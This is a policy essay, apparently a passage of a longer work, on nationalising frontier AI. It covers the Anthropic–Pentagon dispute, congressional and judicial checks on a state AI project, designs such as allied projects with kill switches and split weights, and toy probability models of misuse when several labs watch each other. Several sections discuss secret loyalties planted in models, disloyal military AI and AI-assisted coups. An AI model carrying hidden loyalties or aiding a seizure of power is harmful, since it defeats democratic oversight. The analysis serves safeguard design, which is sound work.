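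Business customers mostly put pressure on Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded worried inquiries from more than 100 of them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. These customers had their own government contracts to protect, so the president could use them against Anthropic without having to persuade them to support autonomous weapons. Individual users were freer to reward the company, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend.

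Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it at least half its revenue from defense contractors and other military-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The company's later growth shows that a lab with many civilian customers can lose the Pentagon's business and keep growing. But Anthropic might not have survived the full ban, since the March injunction prevented most of the estimated losses. A smaller lab that earned most of its money from the government would find it much harder to refuse the Pentagon.

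Some investors also contacted Anthropic with concerns. Others, including the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, filed a brief supporting the company, but these organizations have social aims and may not be typical shareholders. Anthropic's record share sale in the fall is better evidence of investors' views. It went ahead with the Pentagon's label still in force, so the buyers were evidently willing to tolerate the refusal. The sale doesn't show that they would have insisted on it, and they might have been less tolerant if the military had been a larger customer.

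Anthropic's rival OpenAI took the contract but said publicly that the Pentagon shouldn't have labeled Anthropic a risk. Trade associations whose members include other large technology companies filed briefs for Anthropic. One of them, CCIA, called the September ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and complained of the uncertainty it created for contractors. These companies had an interest in the case because a future secretary could use the same law against them. They defended Anthropic's right to refuse, but no other leading lab joined the refusal by turning down military work until the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two limits.

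Publicity both helped and hurt Anthropic. It let voters learn about the disagreement before it was over, and it probably improved OpenAI's contract. According to Lin, it also provoked the punishment of Anthropic. But Trump and Hegseth announced that punishment publicly, and their posts became some of the best evidence against them.

### What an agency could not have done

Anthropic could sue because it was a separate company with something to lose. Federal courts normally hear a case only from someone who has suffered a concrete injury that the court can remedy, a requirement called standing. Anthropic could point to canceled contracts, damage to its reputation and the loss of its right to compete for government work. The 2018 law also expressly let it ask for review.

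The director of a state lab would have none of these. The lab would have no contract with the president to enforce, the president could usually replace its director, and the Justice Department would normally control its lawyers. Courts rarely hear disputes between an agency and the president who runs it. If the director objected to a surveillance program, the argument might take place entirely in classified meetings, and the public might never learn of it.

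Staff at a state lab would also have weaker rights to speak. Lin noted that the government can restrict the speech of its employees and contractors more than that of the general public. She held that this rule didn't apply to Anthropic because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract. The rule would, however, apply to a government researcher. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. That could include a memo explaining why a model isn't safe to use in weapons.

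As a private lab, Anthropic could refuse openly, keep operating and win an injunction in less than three weeks, which is more than a government agency could have done. But its refusal didn't leave the Pentagon without AI, and the government was able to penalize the company for it. If the September ruling stands, other labs will know that a similar refusal could lead to the same label, so a country could have several independent labs but few willing to refuse. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes the company's warning that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

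Anthropic's bargaining position recovered because of its new model, Mythos, and owed little to its legal rights. The company announced Mythos on April 7 but ruled out a general release because of the model's hacking skills. It briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access. Amodei met White House officials on April 17 for what the company called productive discussions, and news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. The Pentagon didn't withdraw the supply chain risk label, and Michael confirmed in September that it still applied, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

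The government had replaced Claude in an evening, on paper, but it wanted Mythos enough to work with a company it officially considered a danger. A lab can refuse more easily when its rivals can't offer the same thing, but that is also when its power over the government should worry people most.

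## The state's own checks and how a state project could add to them

As a separate company, Anthropic could openly refuse the Pentagon, which a government agency could not have done. But a government answers to voters, legislators, auditors and judges in ways that a company doesn't. The fifth premise of the argument against a takeover is that these public checks would not replace the private ones. Whether that is true depends largely on who can dismiss the people doing the checking and whether those people would find out what a classified AI project was doing.

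### Voters and the power of the purse

Unlike the head of a lab, a president can be voted out, but voters can't judge a project they have never heard of. Franklin Roosevelt won a fourth term in 1944 while his government was building an atomic bomb that almost no voter knew about. A state AI project would be harder to hide, because its data centers would use as much electricity as a city. But voters might know it existed without knowing what its models could do or how the president used them. Elections also come at fixed times, so a president who misused the project soon after taking office would not face reelection for almost four years, and a president in a second term would never face it.

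Congress can act sooner by refusing money. The Constitution forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so each new Congress has to decide again. Congress would have more control over funding for an AI project than it had over funding for the wartime atomic bomb, because an AI project would be too expensive to hide in any defense budget. The Manhattan Project cost less than 1 percent of what the country spent on the war, and the army hid it inside larger budget items. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

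However, the government would be taking over businesses that already have customers. Anthropic alone takes in billions of dollars a quarter. If a state lab could keep such income, it could operate for some time without Congress voting to fund it. Federal law normally requires agencies to hand the money they receive to the Treasury, but Congress can exempt them, and supporters of a takeover might ask for an exemption in the name of efficiency. In the 1980s, after Congress cut off military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, White House staff secretly funded them with profits from selling arms to Iran. A state lab with paying customers would be a much easier source of money than those arms sales were.

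### Committees and auditors that work for Congress

The House and Senate intelligence committees would probably oversee much of a classified AI project. Congress set them up after an investigation led by Senator Frank Church in 1975 and 1976. The investigators found, among much else, that three private telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of Americans' international telegrams since 1945. None of the companies had exposed the program, and Congress took 30 years to do so.

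For the most sensitive programs, the executive sometimes briefs only a few leaders. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, was briefed on a secret warrantless wiretapping program but was not allowed to discuss it with his staff. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program. A legislator briefed on a new model's hacking skills under the same conditions would have the same problem. Congress closed its own technology assessment office in 1995. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and sharing information about a project with several legislators from every major party.

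An agency can also interfere with the people investigating it. While Senate staff were examining the CIA's treatment of prisoners, CIA employees improperly searched computers that the agency had set aside for the investigation. An AI project with the best hacking tools in the country could do the same more easily and leave less evidence.

The Government Accountability Office audits federal programs for Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove them, so a president can't fire the auditor over an embarrassing report. But the CIA has resisted the office's audits since the 1960s. Audits also only help if legislators act on them, and Congress kept funding the Pentagon even though it failed every audit of its full accounts from the first one in 2018 through 2025.

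### Congress and the atomic bomb

Congress at first had almost no oversight of the atomic program. According to Belfield, the government kept the program's money in a secret account hidden from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress. But in February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three House leaders about the bomb, and officials told four senators that June. The seven agreed to get the money through Congress without the usual questions. When Albert Engel, a member of the House Appropriations Committee, threatened to bring up the spending on the House floor in 1945, the War Department persuaded him to hold off and later took him and four colleagues to see the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

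Harry Truman came closer to investigating. As a senator he led a committee on waste in war spending, and in June 1943 he asked about a huge plutonium plant being built in Washington State. Stimson asked him to drop the matter. Truman was one of the most effective investigators in Congress, but he agreed on trust, as many legislators would in a war. He learned the full story about two weeks after becoming president in April 1945.

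After the war, Congress oversaw the atomic program much more closely. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine senators and nine representatives, no more than five of each from the same party. The law required the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed." The committee also handled nearly all atomic legislation, so officials couldn't turn to friendlier legislators instead. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it probably the most powerful congressional committee in American history.

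Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could find problems that the executive had missed or ignored. In late 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with very little to stop a pilot from taking off without permission. Their report helped persuade President Kennedy to order electronic locks on nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. This is good evidence that a few legislators with clearances, expert help and a right to information can improve a secret military program.

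The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was much worse at restraint. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed with them. The Joint Committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied Truman to build it, and Truman decided to go ahead. Members often joined the committee because they believed in atomic energy or had atomic plants in their states, and critics came to see it as a promoter of the industry it oversaw. Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint committee on AI would attract legislators with similar motives. It might catch an executive hiding something from Congress, but it might also push for a dangerous system that the executive was reluctant to build.

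### The bomb and the presidency

In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argues that the atomic bomb permanently enlarged the presidency. The Manhattan Project showed that the executive could run a vast enterprise in secret, with money that Congress had approved without understanding what it was for. The bomb then seemed to require constant readiness, a large system of secrecy to protect it, and one person who could order its use within minutes. In Wills's account, presidents extended these habits to covert operations, surveillance and undeclared wars. Once Congress and the public had accepted that the president alone could decide on nuclear war, smaller claims of presidential power were harder to resist.

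If Wills is right, a state AI project could change the government that was supposed to control it. The effect might be stronger with AI than with nuclear weapons, because a president could use AI to read people's mail or run a government department.

One objection is that the bomb gets too much of the blame. Abraham Lincoln and Woodrow Wilson claimed great wartime powers, and Roosevelt greatly expanded the executive, before the bomb existed. The Cold War would have brought a large standing army and more spying even without nuclear weapons. Congress also recovered some power in the 1970s, when it limited undeclared wars and domestic surveillance, although the bomb was as dangerous as ever. Presidential control of the bomb was partly a way to restrain the armed forces, since the alternative was to let generals decide when to use it.

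The objection weakens Wills's claim about causes more than his warning. Congress has regained some control over wars and spies, but for about eight decades no law has required a president to get anyone else's agreement before ordering a nuclear strike.

### Courts and constitutional limits

Federal judges serve for life, so a president can't fire them for an unwelcome ruling. The Supreme Court has stopped a government takeover before. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later the Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do it. A president who seized the AI labs without Congress's approval would face the same objection.

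Courts would be less useful once a classified project was running. Few people could establish standing to sue, because people rarely know that a secret program has harmed them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law by 5–4, because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who sued couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications. The government can also withhold evidence as a state secret. The Court established this rule in 1953, when it let the air force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash. The families obtained the report nearly 50 years later and found that it contained a good deal about poor maintenance but little about secret equipment.

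A government takeover would put a lab under stricter rules in one respect, because the First Amendment and the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches bind the government but not private companies. Criminal law offers less protection against a president. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that former presidents can't be prosecuted for using their core constitutional powers, and that they have at least some immunity for other official acts. Officials who carry out illegal orders can still go to prison if the president doesn't pardon them, but that threat wouldn't deter anyone if AI systems carried out the orders instead.

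### Watchdogs and officials whom the president can fire

People inside the executive can see more of a secret project than any judge can. An inspector general could enter an AI project's buildings, read its logs and question its staff. The law lets the defense secretary halt such an inquiry to protect national security, though Congress has to be told.

A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. According to American Oversight's *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, the Trump administration fired more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's, in its first week in 2025 without giving Congress notice. That September a federal judge found the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate anyone, because the president could give notice and fire them again a month later. An inspector general might still reveal a great deal before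 being fired, but is too weak a check to rely on against the president.

For 90 years, Congress could bar presidents from firing members of independent commissions without good cause. Bernie Sanders's bill would entrust the public's shares in AI companies to such a commission. But on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar bodies at will. By November, an appeals court was considering removals from two more boards (Birle, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026).

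On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court voted 5–4 to keep Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office while her case continued. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, quotes Chief Justice John Roberts on the nation's "tradition of central banking protected from political interference." An AI commission would have no such tradition to rely on, even if it copied the Federal Reserve's structure. The commission's defenders might do better to argue that managing state-owned labs is different from enforcing laws against private parties, which the Court treated as clearly executive. But the Court didn't define the limits of executive power, so it's uncertain whether this argument would work.

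Congress can still control how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to agree. Suppose a law gives an AI project five commissioners, allows three from the president's party and requires four votes for any decision. If the president fires the other two, the remaining three can't decide anything. This protects the public if the project needs the commission's permission to deploy a new model. But if the project can go ahead unless the commission objects, the firings leave the commission unable to stop it. Congress would therefore have to require the commission's approval before any deployment.

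Career civil servants have traditionally been hard to fire for political reasons, which makes it easier for them to refuse an illegal order. This protection is now in dispute. Since early 2026, a new rule has let the president reclassify an estimated 50,000 policy-related jobs and remove their holders' usual right to appeal a dismissal. The administration also argues that Article II of the Constitution, which defines the president's powers, lets it fire career employees regardless of civil service law.

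Courts haven't settled that argument. In June the full federal appeals court for personnel cases agreed to hear a challenge to such dismissals, according to Wagner's *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (2026). CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported that the case, about two immigration judges, could significantly affect other federal workers. Wagner's *Judge* (2026) reports that Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's theory in October and warned that it would upset the constitutional balance. Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026) reports that another judge let a third challenge proceed in early December.

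Even if the employees win, many people on a classified AI project would gain little. The CIA's director can already dismiss staff whenever the director thinks it is in the national interest, and other intelligence employees have fewer rights than ordinary civil servants. A takeover would also give Congress an opportunity to exempt the new lab from civil service rules so that it could pay researchers competitive salaries.

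Congress, the most important public check, is about to get stronger. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Their committee chairs will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and attach conditions to the annual defense and spending bills. But President Trump can veto those bills, and the White House can delay complying with subpoenas for a long time. House Democrats subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021. A delay that long would be a serious problem in AI, where one year's best model is often outdated by the next.

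The premise that the state's checks wouldn't replace the private ones is therefore too strong as a general rule, but nearly right for a secret project directed by the president. Congress, its auditors and the courts are independent of the president, but they learn about secret programs late. Inspectors general and career officials could learn about misuse early, but the president can often remove them.

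### A public lab alongside the private ones

A government could build its own AI without taking over anyone else's. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, argue for this in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. They want the government to own data centers, train models and hire its own experts. They also want it to regulate private AI companies like public utilities. For example, one rule would stop a company from owning several layers of the industry, just as earlier laws stopped railroads from owning the coal companies that depended on them.

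They argue that relying on a few companies is itself a security risk, because one executive may refuse to supply something during a conflict. For instance, Elon Musk withheld satellite service from a Ukrainian attack. They expect public AI to be more accountable than private AI because Congress, the courts and the press would scrutinize it more. They admit that the government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

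Sitaraman and Pascal reject the argument that restraining America's big technology companies would help China. They say that dominant firms often stifle innovation, and that these companies put their shareholders ahead of the national interest. They also point out that admirers of AT&T's Bell Labs forget that AT&T was a heavily regulated monopoly. Other critics think a public lab would be slow, expensive and redundant. Sitaraman and Pascal answer that it would do work that companies neglect, such as safety research, and they cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and the internet as evidence that the government can innovate.

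These are good replies about competence, but the Manhattan Project is an awkward model for democratic accountability. Sitaraman and Pascal also think a superintelligent system, if one appeared, should first appear in a closed, classified facility run by public employees. That might be safer in some ways, but it would remove much of the scrutiny they cite as a reason for public AI.

Unlike a takeover, the plan for a public lab would add a competitor and leave researchers and customers with other places to go. But it would also make a private lab's refusal a weaker check, since the Pentagon could do the work in its own lab. Whether that is good depends on whether the refusal was justified.

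### Dividing a state project

If a government takes over frontier AI, it can still divide the work among organizations that watch each other. These arrangements differ most in how easily someone could reverse them.

| Arrangement | What stays divided | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| A public lab alongside private ones | Ownership, staff and models | Congress could close the public lab. A president could favor it until the others fell behind. |
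| Two rival public labs | Staff, expertise and models | The president could give both the same order. Closing one would be harder. |
| Several AI suppliers for the military | Who trains the military's models | The defense secretary, unless Congress required several |
| One base-training project and many firms | Who adapts and sells the models | Whoever controls the base project, by withholding the next model |
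| A multilateral project | Votes, chips and model weights | The country with the most chips on its soil, at some cost |

The United States has had two rival public nuclear weapons laboratories since 1952, when it opened one at Livermore, California, after the physicist Edward Teller complained that Los Alamos was too slow on the hydrogen bomb. Livermore's first two test devices failed, but it soon became a serious competitor to Los Alamos in weapon design. Since nuclear testing stopped in 1992, each laboratory has reviewed the other's weapons, which helps catch technical mistakes. Two public AI labs could likewise test each other's models for secret loyalties, with better access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025.

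Rivalry between the laboratories did little to restrain the government, however. The University of California ran both for the same agency, and they competed to build better bombs. In 1978 their directors jointly persuaded President Carter to back away from a complete ban on nuclear tests, which would have hurt both laboratories. The two-laboratory arrangement did last. An official task force recommended in 1995 that Livermore give up weapons design, but President Clinton kept both laboratories in the business. Public laboratories gain defenders in Congress and nearby towns, so a president would find it much harder to close one than to direct its work.

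Getting AI models from several projects would protect the military against a disloyal developer. Forethought warns that buying drones from different manufacturers isn't enough if one project trained the AI in all of them. It also suggests hard-wired off-switches that don't depend on the AI, and dividing autonomous weapons among many junior officers so that a general would need their cooperation to use them all.

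These measures work better against a developer than against a president, whom all the suppliers' systems might obey. Even against a developer, they don't offer complete protection. If five suppliers each controlled a fifth of the military's AI and one fifth was disloyal, the other four would have to respond, and Tom Davidson thinks a smaller fraction might succeed if the rest did nothing. Keeping several suppliers also costs more. Congress paid for years to develop a second engine for the F-35 fighter so that two companies could compete, but the Pentagon considered it wasteful and canceled it in 2011. A secretary could use the same argument to end competition among AI suppliers.

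Another design would limit a single project to safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, and leave private companies to adapt and sell its base models. This would stop American labs from racing to train bigger models while preserving competition among the companies that build on them.

The weakness is that every company would depend on the same base model. A secret loyalty planted in it could spread to all their products, and the companies might all lack the expertise to find it. The base project would also get the newest models first and would probably use them for its own research. If the companies held copies of the weights, they could keep using old models after a dispute, but they would have no replacement for the next model.

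### Sharing a project among governments

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on several criteria, using judgment rather than measurement. An allied project ranks first on resistance to misuse, mainly because several governments would have to agree on what it did. Private labs rank second and a national project ranks last. But private labs rank last on legitimacy and safety, and an allied project ranks last on feasibility.

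Will MacAskill's proposal for a multilateral project would give member governments practical ways to resist, as well as votes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* names nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centers. The project would encrypt each model's weights and split them among the members, possibly using a method that lets a set number of members reconstruct a secret together while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

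The voting rules protect the other members less than they first appear to. With 52 percent of the votes, America could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or changing the limits on its behavior, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. But companies could buy up to 23 percent of the shares, without votes. If they bought the full 23 percent and the treaty counted only voting shares, America's 52 percent would be just over two-thirds of the 77 percent that carried votes. Only the founders' rule would then stop America from making major decisions alone.

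The technical protections also have limits. A data center has to decrypt a model to run it, so a country that seized a running data center might get the whole model. The United States could disable the kill switches on its own territory. Its partners could then stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines. That would hurt the United States, but perhaps too slowly if the stolen model already gave a decisive advantage.

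The atomic program is a discouraging precedent for relying on foreign partners as a check. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented to its use against Japan in July 1945. Most of Congress didn't know about the agreement, and a law it passed in 1946 cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain. Two senators were horrified to learn in 1947 that a foreign government had a veto over American bombs. Britain needed American economic aid, and it gave up the veto in January 1948. A public treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to abandon than a secret agreement between leaders. But the partners would still need something the United States couldn't easily do without, and their control of the chip supply is probably the best candidate.

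MacAskill has grown more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. The project would ban all other frontier training in its nine member countries, so researchers who objected to its work would have no rival lab to join there.

### Making a coup harder

Forethought advises against centralizing AI unless other dangers make it necessary. If a government does centralize, Forethought recommends partnerships with private companies over nationalization, with oversight by legislators, courts and ideally allied countries. Forethought also recommends that different teams control different stages of training and that several people review all the code. Under its proposal, written rules would forbid using the AI to benefit a politician or party and require the AI to follow the law. The AI would also alert independent people if someone asked it for help with a coup.

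In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways to run a government project more safely. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause without waiting for their leaders. Someone who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by appointing a representative to argue the case. A group separate from the managers would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and a board of technical experts would have to approve each new training run. Congress would give the board's decisions legal force.

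These rules would deal with some of the problems that silenced scientists such as Leo Szilard during the war. But Hastings-Woodhouse wrote before *Slaughter*, and a president could probably now fire the members of a board with that much authority, so Congress would have to specify that no training run could proceed without the board's approval, even if all its seats were empty.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while taking power, but argues that removing some of them requires more than one person's consent, and that leaders may never consider a coup if safeguards deny them an easy opportunity. This argument is most convincing when someone outside the executive holds part of the safeguard. For example, Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each model right after training and storing copies of the fingerprint in several places. If Congress's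 auditors and an allied government each had a copy, a president couldn't alter a model and pass it off as the one that inspectors had approved. The fingerprint would not reveal a secret loyalty already in the model when inspectors approved it.

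## When several labs are safer than one

With several labs, more organizations could stop a misuse of frontier AI, but more might also attempt one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers AGI that obeys its users and is powerful enough to dominate humanity, and points out that if several people had access to it, any one of them could try to subjugate everyone else. Under a monopoly, fewer people could try this, but nobody else would have similar AI to resist them with. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentrated nor widespread access as automatically safe. It argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

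A simple calculation can show what determines whether several labs are safer than one. All its numbers are invented, because nobody knows how often labs will attempt serious misuse or how often their rivals would stop them. The results are useful for comparing arrangements, but they aren't forecasts.

### Attempts and the chance of blocking them

Suppose there are n labs, and each has the same chance, p, of attempting a serious misuse over some period, such as making the military's AI secretly loyal to the lab's chief executive. Each rival has a chance q of blocking an attempt, and the rivals succeed or fail independently of each other. An attempt has to get past all n − 1 rivals, so the chance that a particular lab both tries and succeeds is p(1 − q)^(n−1). The chance that at least one lab succeeds is:

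1 − (1 − p(1 − q)^(n−1))^n

Suppose each lab has a 2 percent chance (p) of attempting misuse. A single lab has no rivals to block it, so the chance of a successful misuse is also 2 percent. With four labs that never block each other, the chance rises to 7.8 percent because any of the four could attempt it. But if each rival blocks half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight gets past all three rivals, and the chance falls to 1.0 percent. Four labs are as dangerous as one when each rival's chance of blocking an attempt (q) is about 37 percent.

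| Chance that each rival blocks an attempt | 1 lab | 2 labs | 3 labs | 4 labs | 8 labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 7.8% | 14.9% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Two labs are no safer than one when q is 50 percent, because the second lab doubles the number of attempts but rivals block half of them. When the chances are small, the total chance with n labs is about n × p(1 − q)^(n−1), so adding another lab reduces the danger only if q is greater than 1/(n + 1). That threshold is one half for a second lab and one quarter for a fourth. A country with two labs may therefore get little protection from the second, even if labs with the same q would be quite useful in a group of four.

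A q of 0.37 can be hard to reach because blocking an attempt takes several steps. Suppose a rival notices 60 percent of attempts, reports 80 percent of those it notices, and half of its reports lead somebody to act in time. These figures are fairly optimistic, yet together they give a q of only 0.24. With four labs, the chance of a successful misuse would then be about 3.5 percent, higher than with one. Most rivals have no police powers, so much of q depends on whether courts, officials or customers respond to what a rival tells them.

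### Rivals that fail together

The calculation assumes that one lab's failure doesn't make another's more likely. That is often false. The labs might all rely on the same chip supplier, for example, or a secrecy order might stop all of them from reporting what they know. Their AI systems might also share a weakness that makes them miss the same secret loyalty.

Suppose that each rival would normally block half of attempts, but in 30 percent of attempts some common cause disables all the rivals at once. The chance of a successful misuse with four labs then rises from 1.0 to 3.1 percent, which is higher than the 2 percent for a single lab. In this example, four labs are safer than one only if a common cause disables the rivals in fewer than about one in seven attempts.

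A single state project with good checks of its own could be as safe as the four independent labs that watch each other, and safer than four labs that tend to fail together. If it had the same 2 percent chance of an attempt, and its auditors, staff and legislators stopped half of attempts, the chance of a successful misuse would be 1.0 percent. The number of labs therefore doesn't determine the risk by itself.

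But the comparison should also count the private labs' internal checks. If staff and directors at each of the four labs also stopped half of attempts before any rival got involved, the total would fall to 0.5 percent. Misuse by a state project might also do more damage, since the project's leaders would already be close to the armed forces.

It's also doubtful that a state project's checks would keep working at the same rate. Davidson and Hadshar hadn't seen any plan for a centralized project that seemed nearly robust enough, and asked what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge power. Outside rivals also become less able to block a lab as it pulls ahead of them, but they are harder to remove than an internal rule.

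### When the government misuses AI

The government might be the one misusing AI. Suppose the executive wants a system for tracking its political opponents, and each private lab has a 70 percent chance of refusing to build it. If there is only one lab, the executive gets its system 30 percent of the time. If there are four, it can ask each in turn, and at least one complies 76 percent of the time, because all four refuse only 24 percent of the time. The Pentagon had a similar advantage when it banned Anthropic and OpenAI took the Pentagon's business that same evening.

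Having more labs makes abuse more likely to be exposed, because one honest lab is enough to expose a program. If each lab sees enough of the government's work to have a 30 percent chance of detecting the abuse, the chance that at least one of four labs detects it is 76 percent. But having more labs also makes refusal a weaker check, since the government needs only one willing lab to supply the program.

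These two effects can roughly cancel out. If detection always stopped the abuse and didn't depend on which labs had refused, the executive would succeed 21 percent of the time with one lab and 18 percent with four. But if only half of exposed programs ended, the executive would succeed 25.5 percent of the time with one lab and 47 percent with four. Having several private labs therefore protects people from their government mainly when courts, legislators or voters can act on what the labs reveal.

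One lab refuses more reliably than four in this example, but that lab is private and refuses 70 percent of the time. A state lab would probably refuse less often, because the president could usually replace a director who objected. With four private labs, there is a 24 percent chance that nobody will build the system, so a state lab would have to refuse more often than that to do better. The argument from substitution supports preferring one stubborn private lab to four, or making the system illegal for everyone, but it doesn't support giving the executive a lab of its own.

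### Testing the conditions

Several labs therefore protect the public only if they are close in capability, fail for different reasons, have some way to make their objections count, and are unwilling to cover for one another. Three thought experiments show how easily a country could lose one of these safeguards while keeping the same number of labs, or lose a lab but keep most of its protection.

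Suppose one of four labs is a year ahead of the others. The three followers can't detect or resist what it does, so they never block its attempts at misuse. The leader blocks 90 percent of the followers' attempts, and each follower blocks half of any other follower's. If every lab has a 2 percent chance of attempting misuse, the total chance that an attempt succeeds is about 2.1 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single lab. Nearly all of that risk comes from the leader, because the followers can't block its attempts.

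Whether a year is a large lead depends on how long the misuse takes. Placing disloyal AI throughout the armed forces might take several years, and in that time rivals could develop tools good enough to find it, but breaking into military networks might take only one night. The leading labs' public models in 2026 are only months apart, which is more reassuring about disloyal AI than about network break-ins.

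Now suppose that the four labs are equally capable but all sign the same contract with the Pentagon, which classifies the work and allows "any lawful use", the wording that Hegseth's January 2026 order called for in every AI contract. No lab can refuse a lawful request without breaking its contract, so the executive doesn't need to look for a willing supplier. If the secrecy terms silence all four labs together 80 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of them exposes an abuse falls from 76 percent to about 15 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single lab that was free to speak.

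A shared rule can also help if it forbids the abuse. A law against building the tracking system would bind the most willing lab along with the other three, so the executive couldn't get around it by changing suppliers. An agreement among the labs to refuse the work might do the same, though less reliably. But an agreement not to report each other's misconduct would harm the public, because q would fall to zero and the chance of a successful misuse in the first example would return to 7.8 percent.

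Finally, imagine that two of the four labs merge. If each lab blocks half of its rivals' attempts, the chance of a successful misuse rises from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. If each blocks only 20 percent, the chance falls slightly, from 4.0 to 3.8 percent. The executive's chance of finding a willing supplier falls from 76 to 66 percent, and so does the chance that someone detects the executive's abuse.

This treats the merged company as equal to the remaining labs, but mergers can change who is able to compete. Suppose one lab leads the field and each of three followers has only a 10 percent chance of blocking it. The leader then has about a 1.5 percent chance of attempting misuse and getting away with it. If two followers merged and became good enough to block half of the leader's attempts, that chance would fall to 0.9 percent. But a merger between the leader and its closest rival could put the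 combined lab a year ahead of everyone else.

The number of labs can also fall without a merger. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that a government project could monopolize the computing power needed to train frontier models. That might amount to a ban on training them elsewhere, even if the government never nationalized a company.

### The unilateralist's curse

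A lab can cause a disaster without intending any misuse if it wrongly believes a dangerous step is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied what happens when each member of a group can take such a step alone. They assumed that everyone wants to benefit society but estimates the value of the step with some random error. The most optimistic member acts, even if everyone else thinks it is a bad idea. Letting any member act alone therefore biases the group toward acting, even though each member's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

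In their calculation, an initiative has a true value that the agents don't know. Each agent estimates that value with some error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent mistakenly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

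Publishing a model's weights is a good example of this pattern. Three labs might decide that a model with strong hacking skills is too dangerous to publish, while a fourth thinks it will help defenders more than criminals. Once the fourth publishes the weights, the other three can't recall them. Four labs can be safer than one against a slow plot because rivals can block it, but rivals can do very little about a mistake that takes effect immediately and can't be reversed.

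More labs also mean more chances for accidents and thefts. If each of four labs had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of an AI system, there would be an 18.5 percent chance that at least one did. But if all the labs used the same training methods, they would tend to be safe or unsafe together, and the total would be closer to 5 percent, though the labs would be worse at catching each other's failures. Extra labs can also raise the chance that one works out how to build safe AI and shares the method.

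To steal model weights, a spy needs to break into only the least secure lab. If each of four labs had an independent 20 percent chance of losing its weights, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one lost them. A single project would offer only one target, but Davidson and Hadshar point out that attacks on it might come earlier, before its defenses were ready. A project much larger than the separate labs combined could also have more people and buildings to protect.

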